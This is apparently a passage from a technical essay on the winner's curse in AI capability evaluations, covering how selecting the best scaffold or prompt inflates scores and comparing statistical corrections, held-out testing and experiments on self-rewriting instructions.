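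Repeating the held-out test also takes relatively few runs. Selecting among twenty scaffolds on fifty tasks takes 1,000 runs, while testing one winner on fifty held-out tasks takes 50. If half of the error variance comes from variation between runs, running each held-out task ten times takes 500 runs and lowers the standard error from 7.0 to 5.2 points. She can also divide the pool at random many times and average the results, as Zhang and colleagues do with a weighted shortlist instead of a single winner.

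Xu and colleagues used this kind of division to check leaderboard scores. For each of 200 random divisions, they ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The absolute error in the top model's score averaged 2.38 points across benchmarks. A full leaderboard should have a smaller error because it ranks models on twice as many tasks.

Splitting the tasks makes the reported score more accurate, but it doesn't necessarily improve the search. Hu and Tang tried a rule that picks the best candidate on one half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the current version on the other half. Over whole runs, this did no better than accepting any candidate with a higher score. Scores on each half are noisier than scores on the full set, and the rule reuses the same items in later rounds.

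### Re-testing a shortlist

An evaluator who doesn't trust her selection scores might test the top three scaffolds on the held-out set and report the best score. This is a second search, with three candidates. The expected maximum of three independent standard normal draws is $3/(2\sqrt{\pi})$, or about 0.85, so if the three scaffolds are equally good and their errors are independent, the reported score is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average. For scaffolds with a true success rate of 30% and fifty held-out tasks, that is 5.5 points. The best selection score would have been 12.1 points too high, so the second round removes a little over half of the inflation.

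Re-testing several candidates can still help her find a better scaffold. If she uses the second round of scores to choose one, she can keep a third set of tasks to test her final choice. Otherwise, she can name the winner before the held-out test and publish all three held-out scores. The named winner's score is then unbiased even if another scaffold scores higher.

### Nested cross-validation

Cross-validation uses every task for both selection and testing, but it requires repeating the search. Suppose an evaluator splits fifty tasks into five groups of ten. She sets the first group aside, runs the whole search on the other forty tasks, freezes the winner and scores it on the ten. She then starts the search from scratch with the second group set aside, does the same for each remaining group, and reports the average of the five scores. If the search itself uses cross-validation to compare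 candidates, the method is called nested cross-validation because one loop runs inside another.

The common mistake is to run only the inner loop and report the winner's score from it. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) demonstrated the result on simulated medical data with 40 patients and 6,000 gene measurements. The genes carried no information about which of two groups a patient belonged to, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%. After tuning, a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, had a cross-validation error below 30% in 38% of the simulated datasets. With a second type of classifier, this happened in 18.5%. Nested cross-validation removed nearly all of the bias.

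Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, insist that researchers redo the selection from scratch for every new sample of data. They also show that a long search can worsen the selected model as well as inflate its score. They tuned classifiers on a thousand simulated datasets of 64 examples each. The average cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

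Nested cross-validation estimates the average score of the scaffolds that a search procedure returns. Each of the five searches uses only forty of the fifty tasks, so the estimate is slightly pessimistic for a search on all fifty. The searches may return five different scaffolds, so the average is not a score for any one of them. They also share most of their selection tasks, so the spread of the five scores doesn't reliably measure their uncertainty. The method suits automatic prompt search, where five searches take five times the compute of one. A researcher who reads transcripts and writes new tools by hand can't use it well, because she can't forget what she learned in the first four searches when she starts the fifth.

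### Consulting the held-out set again

If the evaluator improves the scaffold after a disappointing held-out score and tests it on the same held-out tasks, the proof no longer applies, because the new winner depends on the earlier result. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets for a series of benchmark rounds and demoting each one to a validation set after use.

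Even modest use of the held-out data to build a classifier can inflate its score on that data. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables, none of them related to the yes/no labels. She kept only variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%.

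Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the held-out set. For an evaluator comparing configurations, it works like this:

1. Choose a tolerance $T$, for example 4 points, and a budget $B$ for the number of times the algorithm may reveal a held-out score. Add a little random noise to $T$.
2. For each configuration she submits, compute its scores on the selection set and the held-out set.
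3. If the two scores differ by less than the noisy tolerance, with fresh noise added for each comparison, return the selection score.
4. If they differ by more, return the held-out score with noise added, reduce $B$ by one and draw new noise for $T$.
5. Stop answering when $B$ reaches zero.

When her selection scores are roughly right, that is all she learns. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a database without exposing any one record. With the noise added, swapping one held-out task for another would barely change the probability of any answer, so she cannot fit her configurations to particular tasks. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting, and in a second version with 20 weakly informative variables, it still let the analyst find a good classifier.

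The number of held-out tasks the guarantee requires grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but it is large even when there are few questions. For twenty configurations, an error of at most 10 points, 95% confidence and the smallest possible budget, the theorem requires about 1.1 million tasks. Dwork and colleagues say the constants in the proof are not meant for direct use, and their simulation used much weaker settings. Still, on fifty tasks each result moves the score by 2 points, and noise large enough to hide that change would also hide most differences between scaffolds.

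Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler mechanism for competition leaderboards. It keeps a record of the best score published so far. If a new submission's score beats the record by more than a fixed margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin, and updates the record. Otherwise, it publishes the old record again, and the participant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the record can rise only a limited number of times, which limits how much anyone can learn about the hidden answers. The published number estimates the best true rate among all submissions so far, which may not be the latest leader's true rate.

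After $k$ submissions on $n$ items, the Ladder's error is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, compared with the worst case of $\sqrt{k/n}$ for ordinary adaptive reuse. This is much better for a competition with thousands of submissions, but for twenty submissions on fifty tasks the Ladder's bound is 0.52 before constant factors, so it guarantees nothing useful. The guarantee also weakens if one person can open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

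Blum and Hardt also give a version that calculates its margin from the data, as one standard error of the item-by-item difference between the new submission and the record holder. If two scaffolds get different results on 15 of 50 tasks, the margin is 7.7 points, so a new scaffold must solve at least four more tasks than the record holder before the evaluator is told of an improvement. She could adopt this rule informally without spending anything. She would miss small improvements, but she could not reliably detect those with fifty tasks anyway.

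### How much harm reuse has done

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined how much harm reusing a test set does in practice. It covers 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where participants submit predictions and see their scores on a public part of the test set. Kaggle reveals scores on the private part only at the end, so comparing the two scores shows how far participants overfitted the public part. Public and private scores nearly agreed, even in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions. The top tenth of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, but typically of less than one percentage point.

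The large gaps occurred mostly where the test sets were very small or the two parts were not comparable. One competition had a public test set of 90 examples, and another had about 4,000 that came from the brain recordings of only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 examples to protect against this kind of overfitting. Blum and Hardt offer one explanation for the good results. A participant who uses the leaderboard only to check whether a new model clearly beats the last one is in effect following the Ladder's rule.

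More recent results on tuning model settings are mostly consistent with this. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) finds that further tuning never led to a worse final choice in about 60% of tuning runs. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 image and text classifiers and compared tuning on the test set with tuning on a separate validation set. With thirty random settings per search, tuning on the test set raised the average test score by 0.1 to 2.8 points. When every model was tuned this way, the rankings hardly changed and the top model stayed the same on all five benchmarks.

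This evidence is more reassuring about which model is best than about whether a model has reached a danger threshold. Raising every model's score by the same amount doesn't change their ranking, but it can push a score past the threshold. The test sets were also far larger than those in agent evaluations. By the square-root rule for nearly tied configurations, half a point on 10,000 items corresponds to about 7 points on 50. Fregonara and colleagues also acknowledge that random search does not learn from earlier scores, so methods that do could overfit more.

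### What can go wrong with held-out tasks

A good task for evaluating dangerous capabilities can take an expert days to write and check, so there may be only a few dozen. Setting half of them aside for re-testing leaves both the search and the reported score imprecise, and each later round of testing needs another unused set.

Held-out tasks may also resemble the selection tasks too closely. Suppose an evaluator has 100 hacking tasks built from ten software projects and divides them at random. Nearly every project then appears on both sides, and a scaffold with tricks specific to these projects will do well on both. The held-out score is a fair estimate for more tasks from the same ten projects, but it may be too high for new software. The evaluator can avoid this by holding out whole projects, but similar tasks still give less information than the same number of independent ones. If fifty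 held-out tasks come in groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, they give about as much information as 17 independent tasks. At a true success rate of 50%, this raises the standard error from 7 percentage points to 12.

The opposite problem is a held-out set that differs in difficulty. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" reports that accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on rebuilt test sets for two image benchmarks, and it attributes most of the drop to differences in the images rather than overfitting. An evaluator who sees the winner drop by 10 points on new tasks therefore can't assume that the whole drop was inflation. For comparison, she can take a scaffold that she fixed before the search and run it on both the old and new tasks. If its score also drops by about 10 points, the new tasks are probably harder.

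People can leak information about the held-out tasks into the search without anyone looking at a held-out score. The engineer who wrote the held-out tasks may also build the scaffold, and add a tool because she remembers a task that needs it. A team may reuse the scaffold that did best on last year's held-out set, then test this year's model on the same tasks. In both cases the winner depends on the held-out set, so the proof fails. As a precaution, someone outside the search team can write the tasks and withhold them until the team hands over a frozen configuration. This does not help with tasks that the model saw in training, which can raise its score on both sets.

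## Corrections when no fresh tasks remain

An evaluator may have used every task in the search and have no time to write more. Several statistical methods can still correct the winner's score using only the record of which tasks each scaffold solved. They rest on different assumptions and guarantee different things. Suppose the winner of her twenty scaffolds solved 21 of the fifty tasks, or 42%, and the runner-up solved 20. The methods' lower bounds for the winner then range from 3% to about 30%.

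A 95% lower bound is a figure that lies below the true success rate in at least 95% of repeated evaluations. For a single scaffold chosen in advance, it is the success rate at which 21 or more successes would have a 5% chance, which is 30.1%. The common shortcut of subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the score gives 30.5%. Neither bound is valid for a scaffold selected because it scored highest. If all twenty scaffolds truly solve 30% of tasks and their errors are independent, the top scorer will solve 21 or more in 62% of searches, and its bound will then be above the true rate.

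### Twenty bounds that hold together

One remedy is to give the scaffolds simultaneous bounds, which are cautious enough that all twenty probably hold at once. If they all hold, so does the winner's. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, stress that the guarantee holds for any choice made after seeing the data. For example, if the evaluator kept the runner-up because it is cheaper to run, its bound would be equally valid.

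The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error equally among the twenty bounds, so each may fail with a probability of 0.25%. The chance that at least one fails can't exceed the sum of these probabilities, 5%, however the errors are correlated. At a true rate of 23.2%, the chance of 21 or more successes is 0.25%, so the corrected lower bound is 23.2% (the shortcut gives 22.4%). Correcting for the choice among twenty scaffolds therefore lowers her bound by about 7 points. The 23.2% is also a valid lower bound on the best available rate, because that rate is never below the winner's true rate.

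Two refinements of Bonferroni make almost no difference to the winner's result. The Šidák correction replaces the sum with the exact probability that twenty independent bounds all hold, and raises the winner's bound by less than a tenth of a point. Holm's method tests claims such as "this scaffold's true rate is above 25%" in order, starting with the one with the strongest evidence. It allows an error of 5%/20 for the first claim, 5%/19 for the second if the first has passed, and so on. This makes it easier to establish a claim about the runner-up, but the winner is tested first, and its test is the same as under Bonferroni.

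Controlling the false discovery rate is a laxer standard. When the evaluator lists all the scaffolds that appear to beat a 20% baseline, the usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, keeps the average share of wrong entries on such lists at or below 5%. That suits a team deciding which scaffolds deserve more work. But the chance of a wrong claim about the winner can still exceed 5%, because that claim can be one wrong entry on a long and mostly correct list.

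### Scaffolds that succeed and fail together

Bonferroni allows for the worst possible pattern of correlation, although scaffolds that share tasks have fewer independent chances of a lucky score. The evaluator can take the actual correlation into account with a bootstrap, which imitates new samples by redrawing from the one she has:

1. Draw fifty tasks at random from the original fifty, allowing repeats, and keep all twenty scaffolds' results on each drawn task together.
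2. For each scaffold, take its score on the drawn tasks minus its original score, and divide by its standard error.
3. Record the largest of the twenty values.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and find the value $c$ that 95% of the recorded maxima do not exceed.
5. Subtract $c$ standard errors from each scaffold's original score.

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) uses the same kind of maximum, calculated from a normal distribution, for its projection interval. With independent errors, $c$ is 2.80 and the winner's bound is 22.5%. If every pair of scaffolds has a correlation of 0.5, $c$ falls to 2.65 and the bound rises only to 23.5%. With a correlation of 0.9, which near-copies of one prompt might have, $c$ is 2.17 and the bound is 26.8%. The method is therefore most useful when a search has tried many small variations. Its bounds are approximate, since fifty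 pass/fail results give only a rough estimate of the correlations.

She has to apply the bootstrap to the errors, as above, not simply to the best score. Berman and colleagues explain that the ordinary bootstrap of a maximum fails when the leading options are tied, because the maximum has a kink there. Bootstraps that draw fewer tasks than the original sample contains can fix this.

Another way to make the correction less conservative is to ignore scaffolds that never had a realistic chance of winning. Zrnic and Fithian's "zoom correction" starts with a wide interval around every candidate's score and narrows all the intervals together. It drops a candidate from the correction once that candidate's interval no longer overlaps the leader's. When one candidate is far ahead, the method gives the ordinary uncorrected interval. In data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between answers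 from two unnamed models, it reduced the number of models that might truly have the highest win rate from nine to six.

The zoom correction doesn't help the evaluator with only fifty tasks. If she makes no assumption about correlation, it improves on the Bonferroni lower bound only when some candidate trails the winner by more than four times the Bonferroni margin. That margin is 21 points for a two-sided interval here, so a scaffold would have to trail by more than 84 points, which is impossible when the winner scored 42%. With 500 tasks, a gap of 27 points would be enough.

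### Taking the win into account

Conditional inference corrects the distribution of the winner's score instead of widening its margin of error. The winner had to solve at least as many tasks as the runner-up, which solved 20, so the evaluator treats the winner's score as a draw from the part of the distribution at or above 20. The lower bound is then 3.4%, the true success rate at which a scaffold that has solved at least 20 tasks would have a 5% chance of having solved at least 21.

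This figure is correct, although it is absurdly low. Even a very poor scaffold that happened to solve 20 tasks would sometimes have solved one more, so a one-task lead is almost no evidence against a low true rate. A p-value is the chance of doing at least this well if the true rate were only some stated value. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives the rule that the conditional method rejects that value only if the winner's p-value is less than 5% of the runner-up's. For a stated rate of 30%, the p-values are 0.048 and 0.085, so the winner's would need to be below 0.004.

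In return, the conditional method gives a stronger guarantee. It holds separately for each scaffold, counting only the searches that scaffold wins, while a simultaneous bound guarantees only that errors are rare over all searches together. The conditional method also provides an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. In this example, the estimate is about 27%.

Andrews and colleagues propose a hybrid method to limit the damage from near ties. It first forms a very conservative simultaneous interval, which fails only 0.5% of the time. It then applies the conditional method, assuming the true rate is inside that interval and using the rest of the permitted error, which is most of it. The final interval can never be wider than the first. Unlike the conditional method, the hybrid method has only an overall guarantee, not a separate one for each scaffold.

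The next table gives 95% lower bounds for a winner with 21 successes at different runner-up scores. The hybrid figures assume normal, independent errors.

| Runner-up's successes | Conditional | Hybrid | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 17% | 23% |
| 15 | 28% | 27% | 23% |
| 10 | 30% | 30% | 23% |

With a clear winner, the conditional and hybrid methods barely reduce the lower bound, but Bonferroni reduces it by the same 7 points as before. In the near tie, Bonferroni gives the highest lower bound, and the hybrid bound is almost as low as its very cautious first step allows. Good scaffolds often finish close together, so an evaluator who wants a lower bound may be better off with Bonferroni, which is also simpler. She must choose the method before she sees the scores, since picking the most favourable of the three bounds is another form of selection.

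Two applications by Andrews and colleagues show the same contrast. One picks the neighbourhoods with the highest estimated upward mobility in each of fifty American commuting zones, where many neighbourhoods have similar estimates. The uncorrected confidence intervals were 1.13 percentile points wide on average, the hybrid ones 3.58 and the conditional ones 21.46. The other is a trial of job training at thirteen sites, in which the San Jose site raised earnings by more than $6,500 and the other twelve showed little effect. Attempts to copy the San Jose programme elsewhere were disappointing. San Jose led by so much that the conditional and hybrid corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. Andrews and colleagues therefore conclude that the later results were worse because the programme's true effect differed between San Jose and the later sites, not because of the winner's curse.

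*Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) finds that, in every simulated setting, the hybrid method gave narrower intervals on average than an earlier simultaneous method by Zrnic and Fithian. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to the selection step. The chosen option then depends less closely on the observed scores, so the conditional intervals can be shorter. The noise sometimes makes the search keep an option that did not score best, which matters little when the top two differ by one task. The evaluator also has to build the noise into her search from the start.

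### Shrinking the winner's score

The methods so far mostly keep the 42% and put a wider margin around it, whereas shrinkage changes the estimate itself. The evaluator replaces each score with its posterior mean, which is the true rate expected given that score. The posterior mean keeps only a share $r$ (the reliability ratio from earlier) of the score's distance from the group average $m$.

Suppose the twenty scores average 30% and each score has a standard error of 6.5 points. If the scaffolds' true rates have a spread of 3 points, $r$ is 0.18 and the winner's estimate falls from 42% to 32%. If the spread is 10 points, $r$ is 0.70 and the estimate falls to 38%. The 95% lower bounds are about 28% and 29% respectively, well above Bonferroni's 23%. The extra precision comes from the prior, the assumed distribution of true rates before testing.

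Smith and Winkler recommend this approach because a correct prior eliminates the expected disappointment. Knowing which scaffold came first adds no information beyond the scores, so the winner's true rate equals its posterior mean on average, whether there are twenty scaffolds or a thousand.

A wrong prior can make the estimate far too low or far too high. Suppose past searches suggest a spread of 3 points, but one new scaffold uses a breakthrough and truly solves 50% of tasks while the rest solve 30%. If it scores 50%, shrinkage will lower its estimate to about 34%. This is the worst kind of error in a danger evaluation, because it understates the capability the evaluation is meant to detect. If the evaluator instead assumes a spread of 10 points when all twenty scaffolds truly solve 30%, the winner's shrunk estimate will still be more than 8 points too high on average.

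Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the scores. Berman and colleagues subtract the variance expected from noise from the observed variance between options, and set the result to zero if it is negative. With only twenty scaffolds, this estimate is unreliable. If all twenty are equally good, the correct $r$ is zero, but about one search in twenty will give an estimate above 0.37. Hu and Tang found similar imprecision in recorded searches with 16 selection items, where single-run estimates of the ratio had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21. Averaged over many winners, however, shrinkage brought the estimate of their advantage from 5.0 points too high to within 0.6 points of the held-out figure.

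Intervals that perform well on average can still be unreliable individually. In simulations based on the neighbourhood data, Andrews and colleagues found that empirical Bayes intervals contained the true value anywhere from 1% to just over 80% of the time, depending on the commuting zone. They did worse where the bell-shaped prior fitted badly.

Tweedie's formula avoids choosing a shape for the prior. Efron studied it as a remedy for selection bias in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). If $f$ is the density of all the observed scores and $e$ the standard error, then

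$$\mathbb{E}[\mu \mid x] = x + e^2\,\frac{d}{dx}\log f(x).$$

Near the top of the range, scores become rarer as they get higher, so the slope is negative and the correction pulls the winner down. If the scores follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $s^2+e^2$, the slope is $-(x-m)/(s^2+e^2)$ and the formula reduces to ordinary shrinkage. If high scores form a second cluster, the formula can pull a score towards that cluster instead of the overall average, so it may distort the scores of a group of real breakthroughs less.

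The slope is hard to estimate at the winner's score, where the data are thinnest. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) shows that any error in the slope is multiplied by $e^2$ in the estimate. With a standard error of 6.5 points, $e^2$ is 42, so a slope that is wrong by 0.1 per point shifts the winner's estimate by more than 4 points. The formula works best with very many estimates, as in genetics, where *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes its use. Twenty scores are too few to determine the shape of a curve's upper tail. Efron's method also assumes independent estimates, as *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) points out, and the scores of scaffolds tested on the same tasks aren't independent.

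When empirical Bayes is impractical, *On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap* (2013) suggests simulating new scores from a fitted model and measuring how much selection inflates them. Empirical Bayes did slightly better where both methods applied.

### Stopping when the result looks clear

All the bounds so far assume that the evaluator ran every scaffold on a number of tasks fixed in advance. If she watches the results and stops when she likes them, she needs a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each task. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true rate, so she can stop at any point and report the latest one.

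One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets on each task at odds that would be fair if the true rate were $p_0$. He starts with one dollar. If $p_0$ is correct, the chance that he ever reaches 20 dollars, however long he plays, is at most 1 in 20. So if he does reach 20 dollars, the evaluator can reject $p_0$. Suppose he spreads his first dollar evenly over strategies suited to every possible rate from 0 to 1. After $S$ successes in $n$ tasks, he has

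$$\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{S}\,p_0^{S}(1-p_0)^{n-S}}$$

dollars. The interval consists of all values of $p_0$ that his winnings have never pushed past the limit. To report only the latest result, she keeps those for which he currently has less than 20 dollars.

For 21 successes in fifty tasks, this interval starts at 22.4%. An ordinary two-sided interval for a test of exactly fifty tasks starts at 28.2%, so the freedom to stop at any time lowers her bound by about 6 points. Both bounds apply to a single scaffold. To cover the choice among twenty as well, she can give each scaffold its own sequence with a permitted error of 0.25%, which lowers the winner's bound to 18.0%.

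These twenty sequences also allow her to drop unpromising scaffolds early. When the scaffolds share tasks, she should run the surviving ones side by side, because one scaffold's result on task 30 is evidence of how hard that task is for another. Each step in a sequence needs a new task, so rerunning old tasks doesn't extend it. Hu and Tang make the same point about an "anytime-valid" test that some self-improving systems use to accept changes. The test's stated error rate applies to one fixed candidate on fresh items, and it no longer holds if the system first picks the best of several candidates or reuses items.

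### When earlier scores shape later scaffolds

When an evaluator's early results determine which scaffolds she tries next, a Bonferroni correction has to count the scaffolds she could have tested as well as those she did. Suppose she tested ten scaffolds, then wrote and tested ten variants of the best one. If another scaffold had scored best, she would have written ten different variants. If she can specify in advance which variants she would make of each scaffold, there are ten original scaffolds and a hundred possible variants. Correcting for all 110 gives a lower bound of 20.5% for 21 successes, compared with 23.2% for a fixed list of twenty.

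The bound falls slowly as the number of possible configurations grows, from about 18% for a thousand to about 12% for a million. She can therefore use a generous count without lowering the bound much, but she has to be able to justify it. The possibilities can be counted when a program chooses from a fixed menu of prompts and tools, but not when a researcher reads transcripts and writes whatever instructions come to mind, because nobody can list what she would have written after different failures. The bootstrap of the maximum has the same problem. It accounts for luck in the scores of the twenty scaffolds on record, but not in the scores of those she would have built if the results had been different.

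Conditional and hybrid inference are hard to apply to an adaptive search for a related reason. With a fixed list of scaffolds, "this scaffold scored highest" fully describes the selection. In an adaptive search, the evaluator must also describe every set of earlier results that would have led her to write this scaffold, and work out the distribution of the winner's score given all of them. That may be feasible for a short automatic search with simple rules, but not for a month of engineering by a team.

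The Bayesian argument for shrinkage holds regardless of why she tried a configuration, but only if the model of the scores is correct. The model gives too much weight to successes on tasks that she wrote the scaffold's instructions to fix. A prior fitted to the first ten scaffolds may also be wrong for ten variants of the luckiest one. Confidence sequences remain valid under adaptive stopping, but if she writes a scaffold after seeing results on the fifty tasks, she has no new tasks left to start a sequence for it.

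### Matching the correction to its purpose

Berman and colleagues compared these families of methods on seven measures in simulated experiments, and no method was best on all of them. The first three measures assess estimates of the winner's true rate: average bias, mean squared error (which increases with both bias and random scatter), and how often a 95% interval contains the truth. The next three are the same measures for the best available rate, and the seventh is regret, the loss from picking an inferior option.

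The main simulations had two options and 20 to 100 observations in total, with 20,000 repetitions of each setting. Cross-fitting, one of the methods tested, divides the data in half, picks a winner on each half, scores it on the other half and averages the two results. An evaluator with a fixed list of scaffolds can do this with existing records. Another method, which was new and based on empirical likelihood, builds an interval without assuming normal errors and uses a different cut-off when the leading options appear to be tied. The table gives the recommended methods for four of the targets. The gap is the difference between the two true means divided by the standard deviation of a single observation.

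| Gap | Bias, winner's true rate | Bias, best available rate | Interval for winner's true rate | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Sample splitting | No difference |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Hybrid or empirical likelihood | Highest raw score |
| 0.8 | Raw score | Raw score | Ordinary interval | Highest raw score |

Methods that did well on one measure often did poorly on another. Cross-fitting nearly eliminated the bias when the candidates were tied, but its estimates varied widely, and its intervals contained the true value too rarely in small samples. Aggressive versions of the bootstrap overcorrected, making the winner look worse than it was. With pass/fail outcomes and few observations, the intervals from sample splitting and the hybrid method missed the true value more often than they should have, while the coverage of the empirical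 likelihood intervals stayed close to 95%.

The top two scaffolds in the running example differ by 2 points, and a single pass/fail result has a standard deviation of about 49 points, so the gap is about 0.04 standard deviations. Berman and colleagues ran another simulation, matched to experiments on a commercial website-testing platform, in which the average gaps were 0.04 to 0.08. Cross-fitting again had the least bias when there were few options, but shrinkage and the bootstrap caught up as the number of options grew. Shrinkage had the lowest mean squared error with few options, and the bootstrap had the lowest with more. Choosing the option with the highest raw score again gave the lowest regret.

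Following these results, the evaluator would keep the scaffold with the highest raw score but not use that score as her forecast. The rest of the ranking is less certain to carry over to her search, because the platform simulation divided 5,700 visitors among two to ten options, giving each option at least 570 observations, compared with fifty for each of her scaffolds. Each visitor also saw only one option, whereas her twenty scaffolds all attempted the same tasks.

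## Searches scored again on unused tasks

Formulas predict score inflation only under stated assumptions, but researchers can also measure it by scoring the winner of a search on several hundred held-out tasks. Hu and Tang did this with language models that rewrite their own instructions.

Each run began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In each of twenty rounds, the model received the current instruction and four of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The software scored these on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, which stayed the same throughout the run. Under the keep-if-better rule, the best version replaced the current one if it scored higher. Hu and Tang then scored the final instruction on 600 held-out items. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting messages to a bank into 77 types of request) and GSM8K (school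 mathematics problems). The models were small versions of Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

Their exploratory experiments were flawed because the mistakes shown to the model came from the selection set, so a larger set also gave the model more to learn from. For the main study, they took the mistakes from a separate pool, drew new held-out items and wrote down five hypotheses before the first of 336 runs. The table gives the averages of eight runs under the keep-if-better rule, in percentage points.

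| Model and task | Inflation with 16 / 64 / 256 items | True gain with 16 / 64 / 256 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 |

With 16 selection items, the final scores were 13 to 20 points too high, and with 256 items they were 1 to 5 points too high. An evaluator with fifty tasks is closest to the 64-item case, where the inflation was 5 to 12 points. The decrease in inflation from 16 to 256 items was statistically significant in three of the four settings and was not quite significant on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

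Easy selection items do not explain the gap. In one group of Banking77 runs, a strict acceptance test rejected every rewrite, so the runs ended with the starting instruction. That instruction's scores on the 16-item selection sets were accurate on average, with a standard error of 4.8 points. On the same sets, the final scores from runs that kept the best rewrites were 13 points too high.

If all candidates were equally good, using sixteen times as many tasks would cut the inflation to a quarter. It fell by that much on GSM8K, but on TREC it fell to less than a tenth, which fits the earlier finding that extra tasks help more when the candidates truly differ in quality.

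The results gave less support to the other hypotheses. Hu and Tang expected larger selection sets to produce better instructions too, and they did on TREC but not on GSM8K. They also expected the search to make Banking77 instructions worse with 16 items, as it had in the exploratory runs, but the average loss was only 0.6 points, well within the noise. Over the same runs the selection score rose by 12.5 points, so anyone watching that score would have wrongly concluded that the search was improving the instructions.

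### Inflated scores and overstated gains

Hu and Tang distinguish between the inflation of a score and the overstatement of a gain. Suppose the starting instruction truly solves 50% of items but scores 40% on an unlucky selection set, and the final instruction truly solves 55% but scores 60%. The final score is inflated by 5 points. The apparent gain is 20 points but the true gain is 5, so the gain is overstated by 15. In general, the overstatement is the final version's inflation minus the starting version's.

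Someone comparing a model with a danger threshold needs to know how much the model's score is inflated. For a claim that a month of elicitation added 20 points, the relevant error is how much the gain is overstated. These two errors can be very different on a small selection set, because the starting score is noisy too.

Overstatement matters most when the search starts from a good instruction. Qwen3.5-4B, a newer model, gained 37 to 39 points on TREC from a one-sentence instruction, nearly all in the first round. Hu and Tang then restarted the search from an instruction that one of these runs had produced. With 16 items, the selection score rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the selection score rose by 6.0 and 3.6 points, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after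 seeing the results of the other half, so they treat the combined significance tests as exploratory.

An evaluator refining a scaffold that already works well is in a similar position. Few real improvements remain, but each new variant can still score well by luck.

### Stricter rules for accepting changes

After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the model and task. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting rewrites, which should let in fewer bad ones by luck. One uses McNemar's test to compare the old and new versions only on the items where they disagree, and accepts the new version if it wins more of those items than luck would easily explain. Another, a Bayesian rule, shrinks each measured gain using typical effects from an earlier pilot run, and accepts the best candidate if its shrunken gain is still positive.

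The Bayesian rule worked well on single decisions with fresh items. With 16 items, the average keep-if-better decision lowered true accuracy by 0.47 points. The Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted changes in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for keep-if-better. More than half of the changes it accepted were still harmful.

The advantage disappeared over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule's final instructions were 2.1 points worse than those of the keep-if-better rule, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points worse to 0.1 better. The rule that confirms each winner on the other half of the selection set was 1.6 points worse. McNemar's test accepted only three changes in 32 runs. None was harmful, but the test missed 7 and 12 points of true improvement in the two TREC settings. Early rewrites of a crude instruction usually help on that task, but 16 items are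 too few to prove that they do.

Strict rules for accepting changes reduce inflation because fewer lucky changes contribute to the final score. But they can leave the evaluator with a weaker configuration, which is a serious problem if she wants to find out whether a model is dangerous. These results favour a permissive search followed by a separate test.

Reusing the selection items may also make the keep-if-better rule stricter as a run goes on, because each new version has to beat a score that already includes luck (the lock-in described earlier). With 16 items, the measured gains from changes accepted in the first round were too high by 9.1 points on average. The formula for fresh items, with typical effects taken from the pilot, predicted 9.0, although it was off by several points for individual tasks. The gains from changes accepted later, against a version that had itself been selected,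 were too high by 5.2 points, compared with a predicted 9.7. The errors still accumulated, and inflation, excluding the starting instruction's own error, rose from an average of 7.6 points over the first three rounds to 13.6 over the last ten.

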